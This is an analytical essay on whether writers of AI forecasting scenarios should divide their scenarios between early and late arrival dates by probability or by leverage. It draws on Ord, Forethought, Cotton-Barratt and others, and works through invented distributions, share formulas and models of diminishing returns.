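# Dividing AI scenarios between early and late arrival dates: by probability or by leverage

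## Arrival dates, scenario sets and the choice between two weightings

An AI scenario is a narrative of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how companies, governments and the public might respond. Forecasters and research groups write scenarios to make abstract predictions concrete enough to plan around or dispute. Every scenario has to place its main events in particular years, but nobody knows which years are right, and well-informed forecasts of the same event differ by decades. Someone writing a single scenario therefore has to choose a date, and someone writing several has to decide how many should show powerful AI arriving within about three years, how many in the 2030s, and how many later.

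Writers can divide scenarios between early and late arrival dates by probability, giving each range of dates a share equal to its chance of being right. Or they can divide them by leverage, giving early dates a larger share on the grounds that people working now can do more to change how an early arrival turns out. Measuring the difference between the two rules requires a definition of what is arriving and a forecast of when.

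### Milestones and dates

The arrival date is the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. People in the field mostly call their beliefs about this date "timelines", and they often don't state the milestone. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the general abilities of a human) to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley, but once inside it they cannot agree on where it began. Ord thinks such terms are still good enough for planning if people check that they mean the same thing before they compare numbers.

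The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses four milestones of increasing capability. The first is an "automated coder" that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The second is full automation of AI research, where the system can also choose research directions and learn from experiments as well as the best human researcher, making human researchers obsolete. The third is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The fourth is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

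Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by effects on the world as well as by skills. Ord uses the term loosely to mean AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and those that mature later will probably face heavy disruption.

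Changing the milestone can shift a forecast by more than most disagreements between forecasters do. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Milestones in the same series can also be years apart. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put about three years between his median date for the automated coder and his median date for AI that matches top experts. He discussed these dates in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview about the group's 2025 scenario.

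A scenario that set each of those milestones at its own median year would make the transition between them more than twice as long as Lifland thinks typical. Lifland's median for the time from the first milestone to the second is only about 1.25 years. This is consistent with the median dates, because medians do not add up when distributions have long tails. The second step is usually short, but a minority of very long delays makes the second milestone's median date later.

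### The shape of a forecast

A probability distribution over arrival dates divides 100% among the possible years. The invented example below uses full automation of AI research as the milestone, viewed from late 2026.

| Years | Chance in each single year | Chance of arrival by the end of the row |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 8% | 13% |
| 2029 | 7% | 20% |
| 2030 | 6% | 26% |
| 2031–2032 | 5% | 36% |
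| 2033–2035 | 4% | 48% |
| 2036–2039 | 3% | 60% |
| 2040–2049 | 2% | 80% |
| 2050–2069 | 0.5% | 90% |
| After 2069, or never | – | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2036. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2028 to 2069. The milestone has an 8% chance of arriving in the most likely year and an 87% chance of arriving later or never.

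Real forecasts look much like this. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, of when AI will match top experts. Its mode is 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo has a reputation for early dates, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by his own modal year. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the forecast and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when such AI will arrive, since it might be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is a far better summary than "four years".

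The distribution of arrival dates has an early peak and a long tail partly because an event still to come cannot have a date in the past, while nothing limits how late it can be. The shape also depends on how fast the inputs to AI progress grow. Lifland told AXRP that computing power and research staff are now growing at rates that companies cannot sustain through the 2030s unless AI has by then automated a good deal of the economy. Slower growth would spread the probability over more years. As an invented example, suppose forecasters know the computing power that the milestone requires only to within a factor of 100. If supply grows tenfold every two years, it crosses that range in four years, and the probability is concentrated in those years. If growth slows to tenfold every eight years, crossing the same range takes sixteen years, and each year gets a quarter as much probability.

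Evidence of slow progress can leave forecasters less sure of the arrival date than they were before. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it probably would, but that if the date came to look later, the uncertainty might spread over more years in the tail of the forecast.

The mode and the median also respond differently to new evidence. If one percentage point is taken from each year from 2030 through 2035 in the table and the six points are placed after 2069, the median moves from 2036 to 2038 and the mode stays at 2028. Lifland reported a similar pattern in his and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Since AI 2027 came out, their medians have moved roughly one to three years later, while their most likely years have changed little. A writer who promises to depict "the most likely date" can therefore mean either the mode or the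 median, which may be quite different years, and can keep using the earlier one while the bulk of the probability moves away from it.

### What a scenario set divides up

A scenario set is a group of written futures that someone publishes or uses together. Each future in it is a branch. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) contains a small one, with three branches in which full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The branches differ in much more than the year:

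- In the 2027 branch, one of today's leading American laboratories very likely gets there first, in a world that looks much like the present one.
- By 2035 China may be the front-runner, today's leading companies may have lost their places, and governments have had a decade to get used to AI at about its current level.
- By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after the milestone is probably slower than in the other two.

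A reader who meets only the first of these gets a picture of the politics and the industry as well as a date.

Such sets serve several purposes. Forethought's three branches support an argument about where money and labour should go, so their readers are mainly funders and researchers. AI 2027 was meant for a wider audience. Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted to give other people something definite to disagree with and build on, and to help those who agreed with it set priorities. They also thought a story would reach many readers who would never finish an abstract argument.

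The allocation of a scenario set is the share it gives to each range of arrival dates. The easiest way to measure this is to count the branches in each range, but length and prominence also matter. A set with one early branch of forty pages and three late branches of five pages each still favours early dates. A branch is also more prominent if it comes first, supplies the title, or is the only one in the summary. A single story gives the whole allocation to one date, and a set with several branches may still cover only one range. For example, both endings of AI 2027 belong to the early range because they differ over whether the leading company slows down, after the same milestones have arrived on almost the same dates.

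The date of a single scenario is also hard to change once the writing is under way. When work on AI 2027 began, 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median, but by publication his median was later. Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and the team made few such changes.

A writer can skew an allocation without noticing, because each branch carries one date but stands for a range of dates, and the writer has to choose where the ranges begin and end. If a writer divides the table above into 2027, 2028, 2029, the 2030s and everything later, and writes one branch for each, the set looks even-handed. But three of the five branches fall before 2030, where only 20% of the probability lies, so early dates get three times the share that their probability warrants.

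### Two rules and what they give

Probability weighting gives each range of dates a share equal to its probability. Leverage weighting gives each range a share proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a unit of effort made now improves the outcome if AI arrives then. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney distinguishes the question of which dates are more likely from the question of which dates allow people to have more impact, and adds that the first has had far more attention.

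We can use the invented distribution again, with a set of ten branches. For illustration, we assume that, compared with arrival after 2039, a unit of effort now does four times as much good if the milestone arrives in 2027–2029 and twice as much if it arrives in the 2030s.

| Arrival date | Probability | Branches under probability weighting | Assumed leverage | Branches under leverage weighting |
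|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2030–2039 | 40% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2040 or later, or never | 40% | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both sets use the same probability forecast, but one has twice as many late branches as early ones, and the other has the reverse. In the second set, the years 2027–2029 have a share of 40% against a probability of 20%. This over-representation is deliberate under leverage weighting.

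For a single story, weighting by probability gives a date of 2036, the median of the plain distribution. Multiplying each year's probability by its assumed leverage and rescaling the total to 100% moves the median to 2031. After listing considerations on both sides, Delaney tentatively suggests that people working on AI safety aim at about the 30th percentile of their distribution. In this example that is also 2031, but the match is a coincidence of the invented numbers. Neither rule gives 2028, the mode of the distribution. A writer who sets the story in that year needs another reason, perhaps that the mode is the easiest date to defend as "likely".

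A post on the blog Multiplier works through a similar calculation with estimates that people actually hold, though its dates are for the most important decisions about AI, not the arrival of a capability. It starts with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The author then counts effort in the first period as worth three times as much as effort in either of the middle two, and effort in the last as worth a third as much. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the last period goes from the largest share to the smallest. The author says the multipliers are quite possibly totally wrong, as they come from a crude reworking of survey answers to a slightly different question.

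The idea of giving early arrival dates more weight than their probability is at least a decade old. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work on early scenarios more than the likelihood and impact of those scenarios alone would justify. He defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the five decades or so after that. His early range therefore runs to 2035 and covers two of Forethought's three branches. He called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it. He left out worlds in which AI does not arrive within seventy years, because present work matters less there. Probability weighting cannot exclude those worlds for that reason, and in the example above it requires one branch in ten to cover arrival after 2069 or never.

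Cotton-Barratt, Delaney and the Multiplier post all discuss how to divide effort, such as research, money or years of a career. A scenario writer divides pages, and readers may take that division as a forecast. Ord notes that some commentators stress what could happen in a few years because it would matter so much, while more cautious ones stress that ten or twenty years is more likely, and that both can be right about the same distribution. In a debate, each side can explain whether it is stressing importance or likelihood, but readers of a scenario set may infer the emphasis from the number of pages each date gets. The writer therefore has to decide beforehand whether early dates may get a larger share of the pages than their probability, and if so, how much larger.

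## What leverage means and how it combines with probability

### One more unit of effort, given the date

Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy, conditional on the arrival date. Suppose a researcher could spend an extra year on AI safety and learned that AI research would be fully automated in 2028. The good they could expect to do with that year is their leverage in 2028 worlds. Their leverage would be different if the date were 2045, and neither value depends on which date is more likely.

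Leverage is the marginal effect of one more year of work, given everything other people will do. Safety research as a whole could decide how a world turns out and still offer a newcomer little leverage, because thousands of others are doing it. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models use a similar quantity, m(X), which is the chance that one more unit of work solves problem X. He multiplied it by p(X), the chance that people will face the problem, to get the value of a little extra work: v(X) = p(X) × m(X). Leverage is slightly broader than m(X) because it also includes how much a solution is worth, which may vary between worlds. Cotton-Barratt uses the word "leveraged" differently, to describe strategies that generate more work later, such as persuading other people to enter the field.

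A marginal figure holds only near the current division of effort. If thousands of people switched to preparing for 2028, the next person to join them would add less.

Leverage also depends on who is acting and what they are trying to do, even when the forecast is the same. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought judges that efforts to stop AI from taking over probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away. It places researchers and policy specialists who can start at once at the near end of that range, and funders at the far end, partly because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, on the assumption that AI does not take over, Forethought favours dates more than ten years away.

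A fair comparison of leverage across arrival dates assumes that effort goes to its best available use for each date. Outreach to secondary-school pupils, for example, does much less good if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Judging every date by the value of this outreach would suggest that early scenarios offer almost no leverage, when the outreach is only a poor strategy for those scenarios.

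### Risk, neglectedness and other near neighbours

Leverage depends partly on neglectedness and tractability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calculates the good done by one extra person or dollar as the product of three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability, often called tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one extra person or dollar provides, which is larger when the problem already gets less effort.

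An invented example shows why neglectedness alone can mislead. Suppose AI safety will have received 10,000 person-years of work if AI arrives in 2028 and 100,000 if it arrives in 2045. One more person-year is then a ten times larger proportional increase in the early world. But suppose also that doubling the work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the early world and by 10 points in the late one, where people have time to use the results. An extra person-year would then reduce risk about twice as much in the early world as in the late one, rather than ten times as much.

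80,000 Hours normally measures a problem's neglectedness by the people and money already devoted to it, and says it has no general way to adjust for problems that will attract much more effort in future. This makes it hard to compare arrival dates, because the number of people working on AI safety today is the same whichever date turns out to be right. The difference in neglectedness comes entirely from future effort, which is harder to estimate.

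The level of risk is also a poor guide to leverage. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of taking over in an early world and a 20% chance in a late one, and an extra research team would lower those chances by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points respectively. The late world is much safer, yet the team has twice as much leverage there. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about human extinction in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), where he says that a period of high risk that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would not help anyone decide what to do.

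Urgency is how much would be lost by waiting. Preparation for an arrival in 2028 is urgent whether or not it would work, because it has to happen now or not at all. Decision importance, a term from the Multiplier post, concerns when people will make the choices that matter most for how AI turns out. Outsiders may be unable to influence a choice even when it matters a great deal.

MacAskill asks whether the present is an unusually influential time in history. He measures a time's influence by the expected good that a unit of resources does if people spend it directly at that time instead of investing it. In his earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to an altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second. He has in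 mind altruists whose main concern is the long-run future.

MacAskill compares times that all happen, so people can save resources at one time and use them at a later one. He calculates that money growing at 5% a year would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years. But only one AI arrival date will come true, so nobody can save effort in a world where AI arrives in 2028 and use it in one where AI arrives in 2045. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that we live at the most influential time. A scenario writer can agree with him and still hold that work done in 2026 achieves four times as much if AI arrives early as if it arrives late.

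His definition leaves out investment, in which he includes time spent recruiting more altruists. A comparison of arrival dates has to include investment, because savings and recruits are much of what present effort can contribute to a late scenario. Excluding them would bias the comparison towards early dates. Cotton-Barratt's estimates favour early scenarios when he counts only the direct effects of work, and later ones when he counts only its effect on the growth of the field. It is also hard to say what counts as investment. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, asks why time spent increasing the number of altruists should count if money spent on the same goal, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful, does not.

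Mogensen raises a second problem that also applies to scenarios, which is whose beliefs determine how much good an action can be expected to do. One solution he considers is to work out what people would choose given their own beliefs, then use ours to evaluate that choice. This suits scenarios well because the readers choose what to do and the writer estimates how much good it would do. A branch that prompts its readers to do something useless has no leverage, even if the world it depicts has many good opportunities that they failed to notice.

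### The share formula and its thresholds

Call the probability of a range of dates p(i) and its leverage L(i). Leverage weighting gives that range the share

share(i) = p(i)L(i) / Σ p(j)L(j),

where the sum runs over all the ranges. The sum is also the average leverage, with each range counted according to its probability. If A stands for that average, then

share(i) / p(i) = L(i) / A.

A range therefore gets a share larger than its probability exactly when its leverage is above average. If early dates have more leverage than every other range, their share exceeds their probability, however unlikely they are. Only relative leverage matters, since multiplying every range's leverage by ten leaves the shares unchanged.

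In the invented example, early dates, the 2030s and later dates have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% and leverages of 4, 2 and 1, so the average leverage is 2. The 2030s have average leverage, so their share equals their probability of 40%, even though effort there does twice as much good as it does later. If the early leverage rises from 4 to 10, the average becomes 3.2. The share of the 2030s then falls to 25% because their leverage, though unchanged, is now below average.

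Early dates can also be heavily over-represented relative to their probability and still fill only a few pages. Suppose they have a probability of 2% and four times the leverage of all other dates. Weighting by leverage raises their share to about 7.5%, nearly four times their probability, but that is still less than one branch in a set of ten.

Early dates need much more leverage to make up a majority of the set. Let p be the probability of early dates, and let k be their leverage divided by the average leverage of the remaining dates. The early share is then pk / (pk + 1 − p), which reaches one half when k = (1 − p)/p. For larger shares, it is easier to work in odds, because the odds of the early share equal the odds of the early probability multiplied by k.

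| Probability of early dates | Leverage ratio for half the set | Leverage ratio for four-fifths of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 76 |
| 10% | 9 | 36 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 25% | 3 | 12 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 6 |

If there is any chance of a later arrival, and effort now would do any good in that case, later dates get a positive share of the set, however much more leverage early dates have. A writer can still end up with only early branches through rounding, because a 15% share may be too small for a whole branch in a set of two or three, though it gives one or two branches in a set of ten.

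The same forecast also gives different shares for different audiences, because leverage differs between actors. A writer therefore has to decide who the readers are before applying the formula. Suppose early dates have a probability of 20%, researchers have a leverage of 4 in early worlds and 1 in late ones, and funders have a leverage of 1 in early worlds and 2 in late ones. A set of scenarios written only for the researchers would be 50% early, and one written only for the funders would be 11% early. If the readers included equal numbers of both groups, and both were equally responsive to the scenarios, the average leverage would be 2.5 in early worlds and 1.5 in late ones, and the set would be 29% early.

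### A calculation from 2026

The Multiplier post *Timelines to what?*, whose weighted shares appeared above, tries to put numbers into this kind of formula. Its author, who posts on forums as tlevin, works on AI policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The post proposes planning around a distribution of "decision importance, adjusted for leverage", or DIAL. Its figures for decision importance come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

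| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, so the average multiplier is 1.03. The two middle periods have a multiplier of 1, just below the average, so their shares shrink slightly. The early period's share grows both because its own multiplier is high and because the multiplier for the years after 2036 is low. If those late years also had a multiplier of 1, the early share would be 35%. For the early share to reach half, the early multiplier would have to rise from 3 to about 3.9.

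The author adapted the multipliers from the median answers to an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. The author doubts them and thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones, so the 44% figure could be well off in either direction.

The decision importance in the second column falls later than Greenblatt's forecast of arrival. According to the post, he gives roughly a 25% chance of AI research being fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, but puts only 40% of decision importance before 2033. The author explains that the important choices fall in the years both before and after a milestone. People have probably made some of them already, and if humanity survives the most dangerous period, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology.

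Using arrival dates instead would make a considerable difference. In his essay for Forethought, Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Those terms match the post's periods almost exactly. Weighting these probabilities by the post's multipliers gives shares of 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%.

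The 44% describes decisions that people make before 2029, including in worlds where AI arrives in 2032, so a scenario writer can't copy it as the share for early arrival. Similarly, a branch where AI arrives in 2028 will contain important decisions from 2030. To turn the post's figures into an allocation, a writer would have to say how the decisions in each branch are spread over the years, which the post had no reason to do.

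It was written to help with choices such as whether to take a master's degree in public policy. The student in its example would study from January 2027 to December 2028 and then have 40% more impact in each year of work until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are tied, because starting work at once gives seven years of work and studying first gives five years with 1.4 times the impact.

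Weighting the shares by decision importance makes going straight to work better than taking the degree. Suppose the student achieves nothing while studying, and each percentage point counts as one unit of impact without the degree and 1.4 with it. Before weighting, someone who skips the degree gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units by the end of 2036, while someone who takes it misses the first period and gets 1.4 × 45 = 63. After weighting, going straight to work gets about 87 units and the degree about 61. The author compares going straight to work to arriving at a fire immediately with a less powerful hose.

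This conclusion is fairly robust, even though the multipliers are uncertain. Going straight to work is the better choice if the early multiplier exceeds 1.2. If the degree kept helping after 2036 and those later years counted in full, the threshold would rise to about 2.3, still below the post's value of 3.

The exact multiplier matters more to a scenario writer than to the student. With the post's other figures unchanged, the years before 2029 get a share of 24% if the early multiplier is 1.2 and 44% if it is 3. The student gets nearly the same advice across that range, because the student only needs to know which option is better. The writer has to know the size of the share to decide how many branches to set in the early years, which in a set of ten would be two with the lower multiplier and four with the higher one.

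### The argument in premises

The case for giving early dates a particular share above their probability can now be set out as three claims:

1. Writers should allocate scenarios by the good that the scenarios do through their readers' actions.
2. Effort made now does more good in early-arrival worlds than in later ones.
3. The difference is large enough to justify the proposed share.

The first two claims support some over-representation of early dates but don't establish how much. Ord claims about this much when he recommends that governments, civil society and academics focus "somewhat more" on early dates than the raw probabilities warrant. A writer who wants half the branches to show arrival before 2030 also needs to support the claim about size with a probability and a leverage ratio.

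Critics who reply that AI will probably arrive later are disputing how large a share of the scenarios early dates should get. They can accept that effort goes further in early worlds. They show that an unlikely range of dates needs much higher leverage than the rest to get a large share. If early dates have a probability of 10%, for example, they need nine times the leverage of the rest to get half the scenarios. The objection matters little to a writer who has given early dates a share only slightly above their probability.

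A more fundamental reply is that slow investments have time to produce results if AI arrives late. This disputes the claim that work done now does more good if AI arrives early. People could spend a year of effort in 2026 training researchers or building institutions. If that work has large enough returns by 2045, later dates may have higher leverage, and the formula would then over-represent them relative to their probability.

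Another objection to the same claim about leverage is that very early worlds may leave no time to act. An action that takes three years to have an effect does nothing for a world in which AI arrives in eighteen months. Leverage might therefore rise as the arrival date gets closer and then collapse. In the invented distribution, 2027 has a probability of 5% and 2028–2029 has 15%. Suppose leverage is 1 in 2027 and 5 in the following two years. The early range still has an average leverage of 4 and a share of 40%, but 2027 gets only 2.5% of the set and 2028–2029 gets the other 37.5%. A writer who put all the early branches in 2027 would give the early range the correct share but place most of it in the wrong year.

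None of these replies addresses the claim that the good done through readers' actions should determine how branches are allocated. Someone can accept every estimate of leverage and still reject that claim, for instance because readers will take the number of early branches as a forecast and plan badly. A writer who accepts the claim still needs a reason to divide the set in proportion to p(i)L(i). If every extra branch on a range did as much good as the one before, the best set would give all its branches to the range with the highest leverage-weighted probability per branch.

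## The case for early dates: less total work, clearer targets and the order of tasks

The main argument that work done now does more good if AI arrives early is that people will have done less work in total by then. A researcher who starts at the beginning of 2027 has two years before an arrival at the end of 2028 and nineteen before one at the end of 2045, by which time many more people will probably have joined in. If each extra year of work on a problem achieves less than the one before, a year of work now adds more when the total stays small. Cotton-Barratt expressed this argument as a formula in a 2015 paper for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and collected numbers for it from researchers there.

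### How fast returns diminish

The formula needs a rule for how much less each extra year achieves. Cotton-Barratt had worked one out in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that people solve a problem once their total work on it reaches a threshold, D. For many research problems, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test for this degree of uncertainty, he suggests that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D. Someone this unsure should spread their belief fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, making each tenfold range within the plausible limits about equally likely.

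As an invented example, take the plausible limits for making advanced AI safe to be 100 and 1,000,000 person-years. Four tenfold ranges lie between them, and each has a 25% chance of containing D. The chance of success after z person-years is then

log(z/100) / log(1,000,000/100),

which is 25% after 1,000 person-years and 50% after 10,000. Every doubling of the total adds about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes ten times the work, so each person-year achieves a tenth as much. In general, one more person-year raises the chance of success by 1/(zw), where w is the natural logarithm of the upper limit divided by the lower one, about 9.2 here. Its value therefore falls in proportion to 1/z.

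The relevant z is the total work done by the time AI arrives, because an extra person-year turns failure into success only if that total would otherwise have fallen just short of D. A year of work in 2026 is therefore worth less if thousands of people will join the field in the 2030s. One more person-year raises the chance of success by about 0.011 percentage points if the total would otherwise be 1,000 person-years, but by only about 0.0011 points if it would be 10,000.

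AI safety consists of many problems, each with its own threshold. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the logarithmic rule from single problems to whole research fields. But the rule can fail when people know something about the minimum or maximum work a solution needs. If every solution includes 1,000 person-years of routine work on top of the unknown part, an extra person-year has no leverage in a world that will reach only 800. If a slow method is certain to work after 100,000 person-years, an extra person-year is unusually valuable in a world that would otherwise fall just short of that total, and worthless in a world that will go well past it.

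### The estimates of 2015

Cotton-Barratt compared the problem of making AI safe if it arrives soon with the problem of making it safe if it arrives later. The value of extra work on each is his product p(X) × m(X), probability times marginal chance of success. By the logarithmic rule, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is the total work that X will have received by the deadline, and n(X) is relevance, meaning how useful a unit of work is now compared with one done when AI is close. Dividing the value for "soon" by the value for "later" gives his first model:

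v(soon)/v(later) = [p(soon)/p(later)] × [n(soon)/n(later)] × [r(later)/r(soon)]

He left out w, the width of the range of possible difficulties, because it changes the result little. Even if one problem's difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other's over three, the ratio would change by only a factor of two.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. They gave eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other two ratios without one. The last two columns below show the first model's result when one ratio is set to its lowest or highest estimate and the other two stay at their medians.

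| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Result with lowest estimate | Result with highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 25.5 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the "soon" problem does about three times as much direct good as one on the "later" problem. In the share formula, early arrival has a probability of 18% (excluding worlds with no AI within seventy years) and a leverage ratio of 15. Weighting by leverage would raise its share to 77%.

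Only the lowest estimate of total work reverses the result by itself. Changing all three ratios together has a much larger effect, giving a result of 0.12 at their lowest values and about 150 at their highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might change a definite preference for early scenarios into a definite preference for later ones. He still concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that a very good opportunity on one side is often better than a typical one on the other.

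To compare total work, the model needs the average of 1/r, which differs from 1 divided by the average of r, as Cotton-Barratt briefly mentions. Suppose the early total is sure to be 1,000 person-years, while the later total is equally likely to be 18,000 or, if interest in AI safety collapses during a long slump, 2,000. The average later total is 10,000, which suggests a ratio of 10. But the average of 1/r is 1/3,600, so the correct ratio is 3.6, and with the other medians the result drops from 3.3 to 1.2. A late world in which the field has shrunk is also neglected, and it accounts for most of the value of working on late worlds now.

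The result also depends heavily on the logarithmic rule. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total, a tenfold difference in total work would change that value only 3.2-fold. The first model would then give about 1.04, practically a tie. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

### When present work brings in more work

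The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this particularly questionable and built a second model that assumes the opposite extreme. In it, the total work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done until AI arrives. Raising today's total by 1% therefore raises the total in every later year by 1%. One person-year added to a total of 100 becomes 100 extra person-years by the time the total reaches 10,000.

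Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is 100 or 10,000, so the deadline drops out of the calculation. All that matters is how large a percentage one person-year adds today. This depends on h(X), the work on problem X so far:

v(soon)/v(later) = [p(soon)/p(later)] × [h(later)/h(soon)]

The five estimates of the second ratio were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. With the median, the product is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so by this estimate work on the "later" problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the "soon" one.

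Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions. The first omits what may be the main benefit of starting early on a distant problem, that it encourages others to work on it too. The second exaggerates this benefit because it assumes that growth never levels off and is unaffected by outside events. He thought the truth was probably in between, and that the results weakly favoured more work on early scenarios.

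For a scenario writer, the two models are closer than the figures of 3.3 and 0.66 suggest. The second model favours later work only because the estimators thought late arrival much more probable. It still gives early arrival three times the leverage of late arrival, so weighting by leverage would give early dates a share of 40%, compared with their probability of 18%. Both models therefore support over-representing early dates, by a factor of about four in the first model and about two in the second.

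However, the estimators chose a ratio of 3 because they thought past work had mostly addressed later arrival. If past work helps equally whether AI arrives early or late, the ratio is 1, and the second model gives each range of dates a share equal to its probability. If past work has mostly addressed early arrival, the ratio is below 1 and later dates have more leverage.

### When "soon" means two or three years

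These figures are from 2015, when "soon" covered every date up to 2035 and few people worked on AI safety. Justifying a large share for arrival by 2028 requires new estimates, even if the form of the model still holds.

Less time now remains before an early arrival, which makes extra work scarcer, but the field has also built up past work that would help in an early world. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how fast the field grows. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many people and much money to AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year, and thinks a similar pace is plausible for another decade or two. The table applies those two rates to yearly AI safety work from the start of 2027. It shows how many times more work the field would have done by the end of 2035 or 2045 than by the end of 2028. The columns that count past work assume that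 the field has always grown at the same rate.

| Annual growth | 2035, counting past work | 2045, counting past work | 2035, new work only | 2045, new work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 44 | 11.5 | 122 |

If past work remains useful and the field grows by 10% a year, about 83% of all the work that could help with an arrival at the end of 2028 has already been done. For someone starting in 2027, a 2028 arrival is then only about twice as neglected as a 2035 arrival. If most past work is obsolete because it concerned systems that nobody builds any more, the 2028 arrival is six or more times as neglected. The argument from scarcity therefore depends partly on how much past AI safety research remains useful, which was hardly an issue for the estimates made in 2015.

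If we keep the old median of 1.5 for relevance and count past work, a 2028 arrival has 2.9 to 7.2 times the leverage of a 2035 arrival. An early range with a probability of 20% needs a ratio of 4 to fill half a scenario set. The revised estimates range from below 4 to above it, and they do not account for the possibility that two years are too short for the extra work to take effect.

Two of Forethought's other expectations would widen the gap. It thinks governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice the danger in a later world and will spend more on addressing it. It also thinks progress around the milestone will probably be slower then, which would give people more time to employ AI systems as safety researchers. Forethought counts the second point in favour of later dates for funders, who could spend a great deal on AI labour. But in Cotton-Barratt's first model, that labour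 makes a year of human research in 2026 less valuable in a later world, because it adds to an already large total.

The way effort is now divided may reduce the advantage of working on early scenarios. Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people were avoiding this work. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about early arrival, but he believes that people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. If he is right, society neglects early scenarios while the field already gives them a lot of attention, so one more official preparing for 2028 adds more than one more specialist.

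### Aiming at something close

The relevance term in Cotton-Barratt's model comes from Ord's idea of nearsightedness. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared the future to a distant object whose shape is hard to make out. He imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer and may later learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

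An expert survey put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, so Ord expected most of the risk to lie 25 years or more ahead. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on setting direction and building up people, skills and money, and leaving most of the specialist research for later decades. For someone choosing in 2026 which scenario to work on, the same reasoning favours research aimed at an arrival in 2028, because less can change in two years than in twenty. Being unable to see far ahead matters much less for money, influence and general skills, since people can decide later how to use them.

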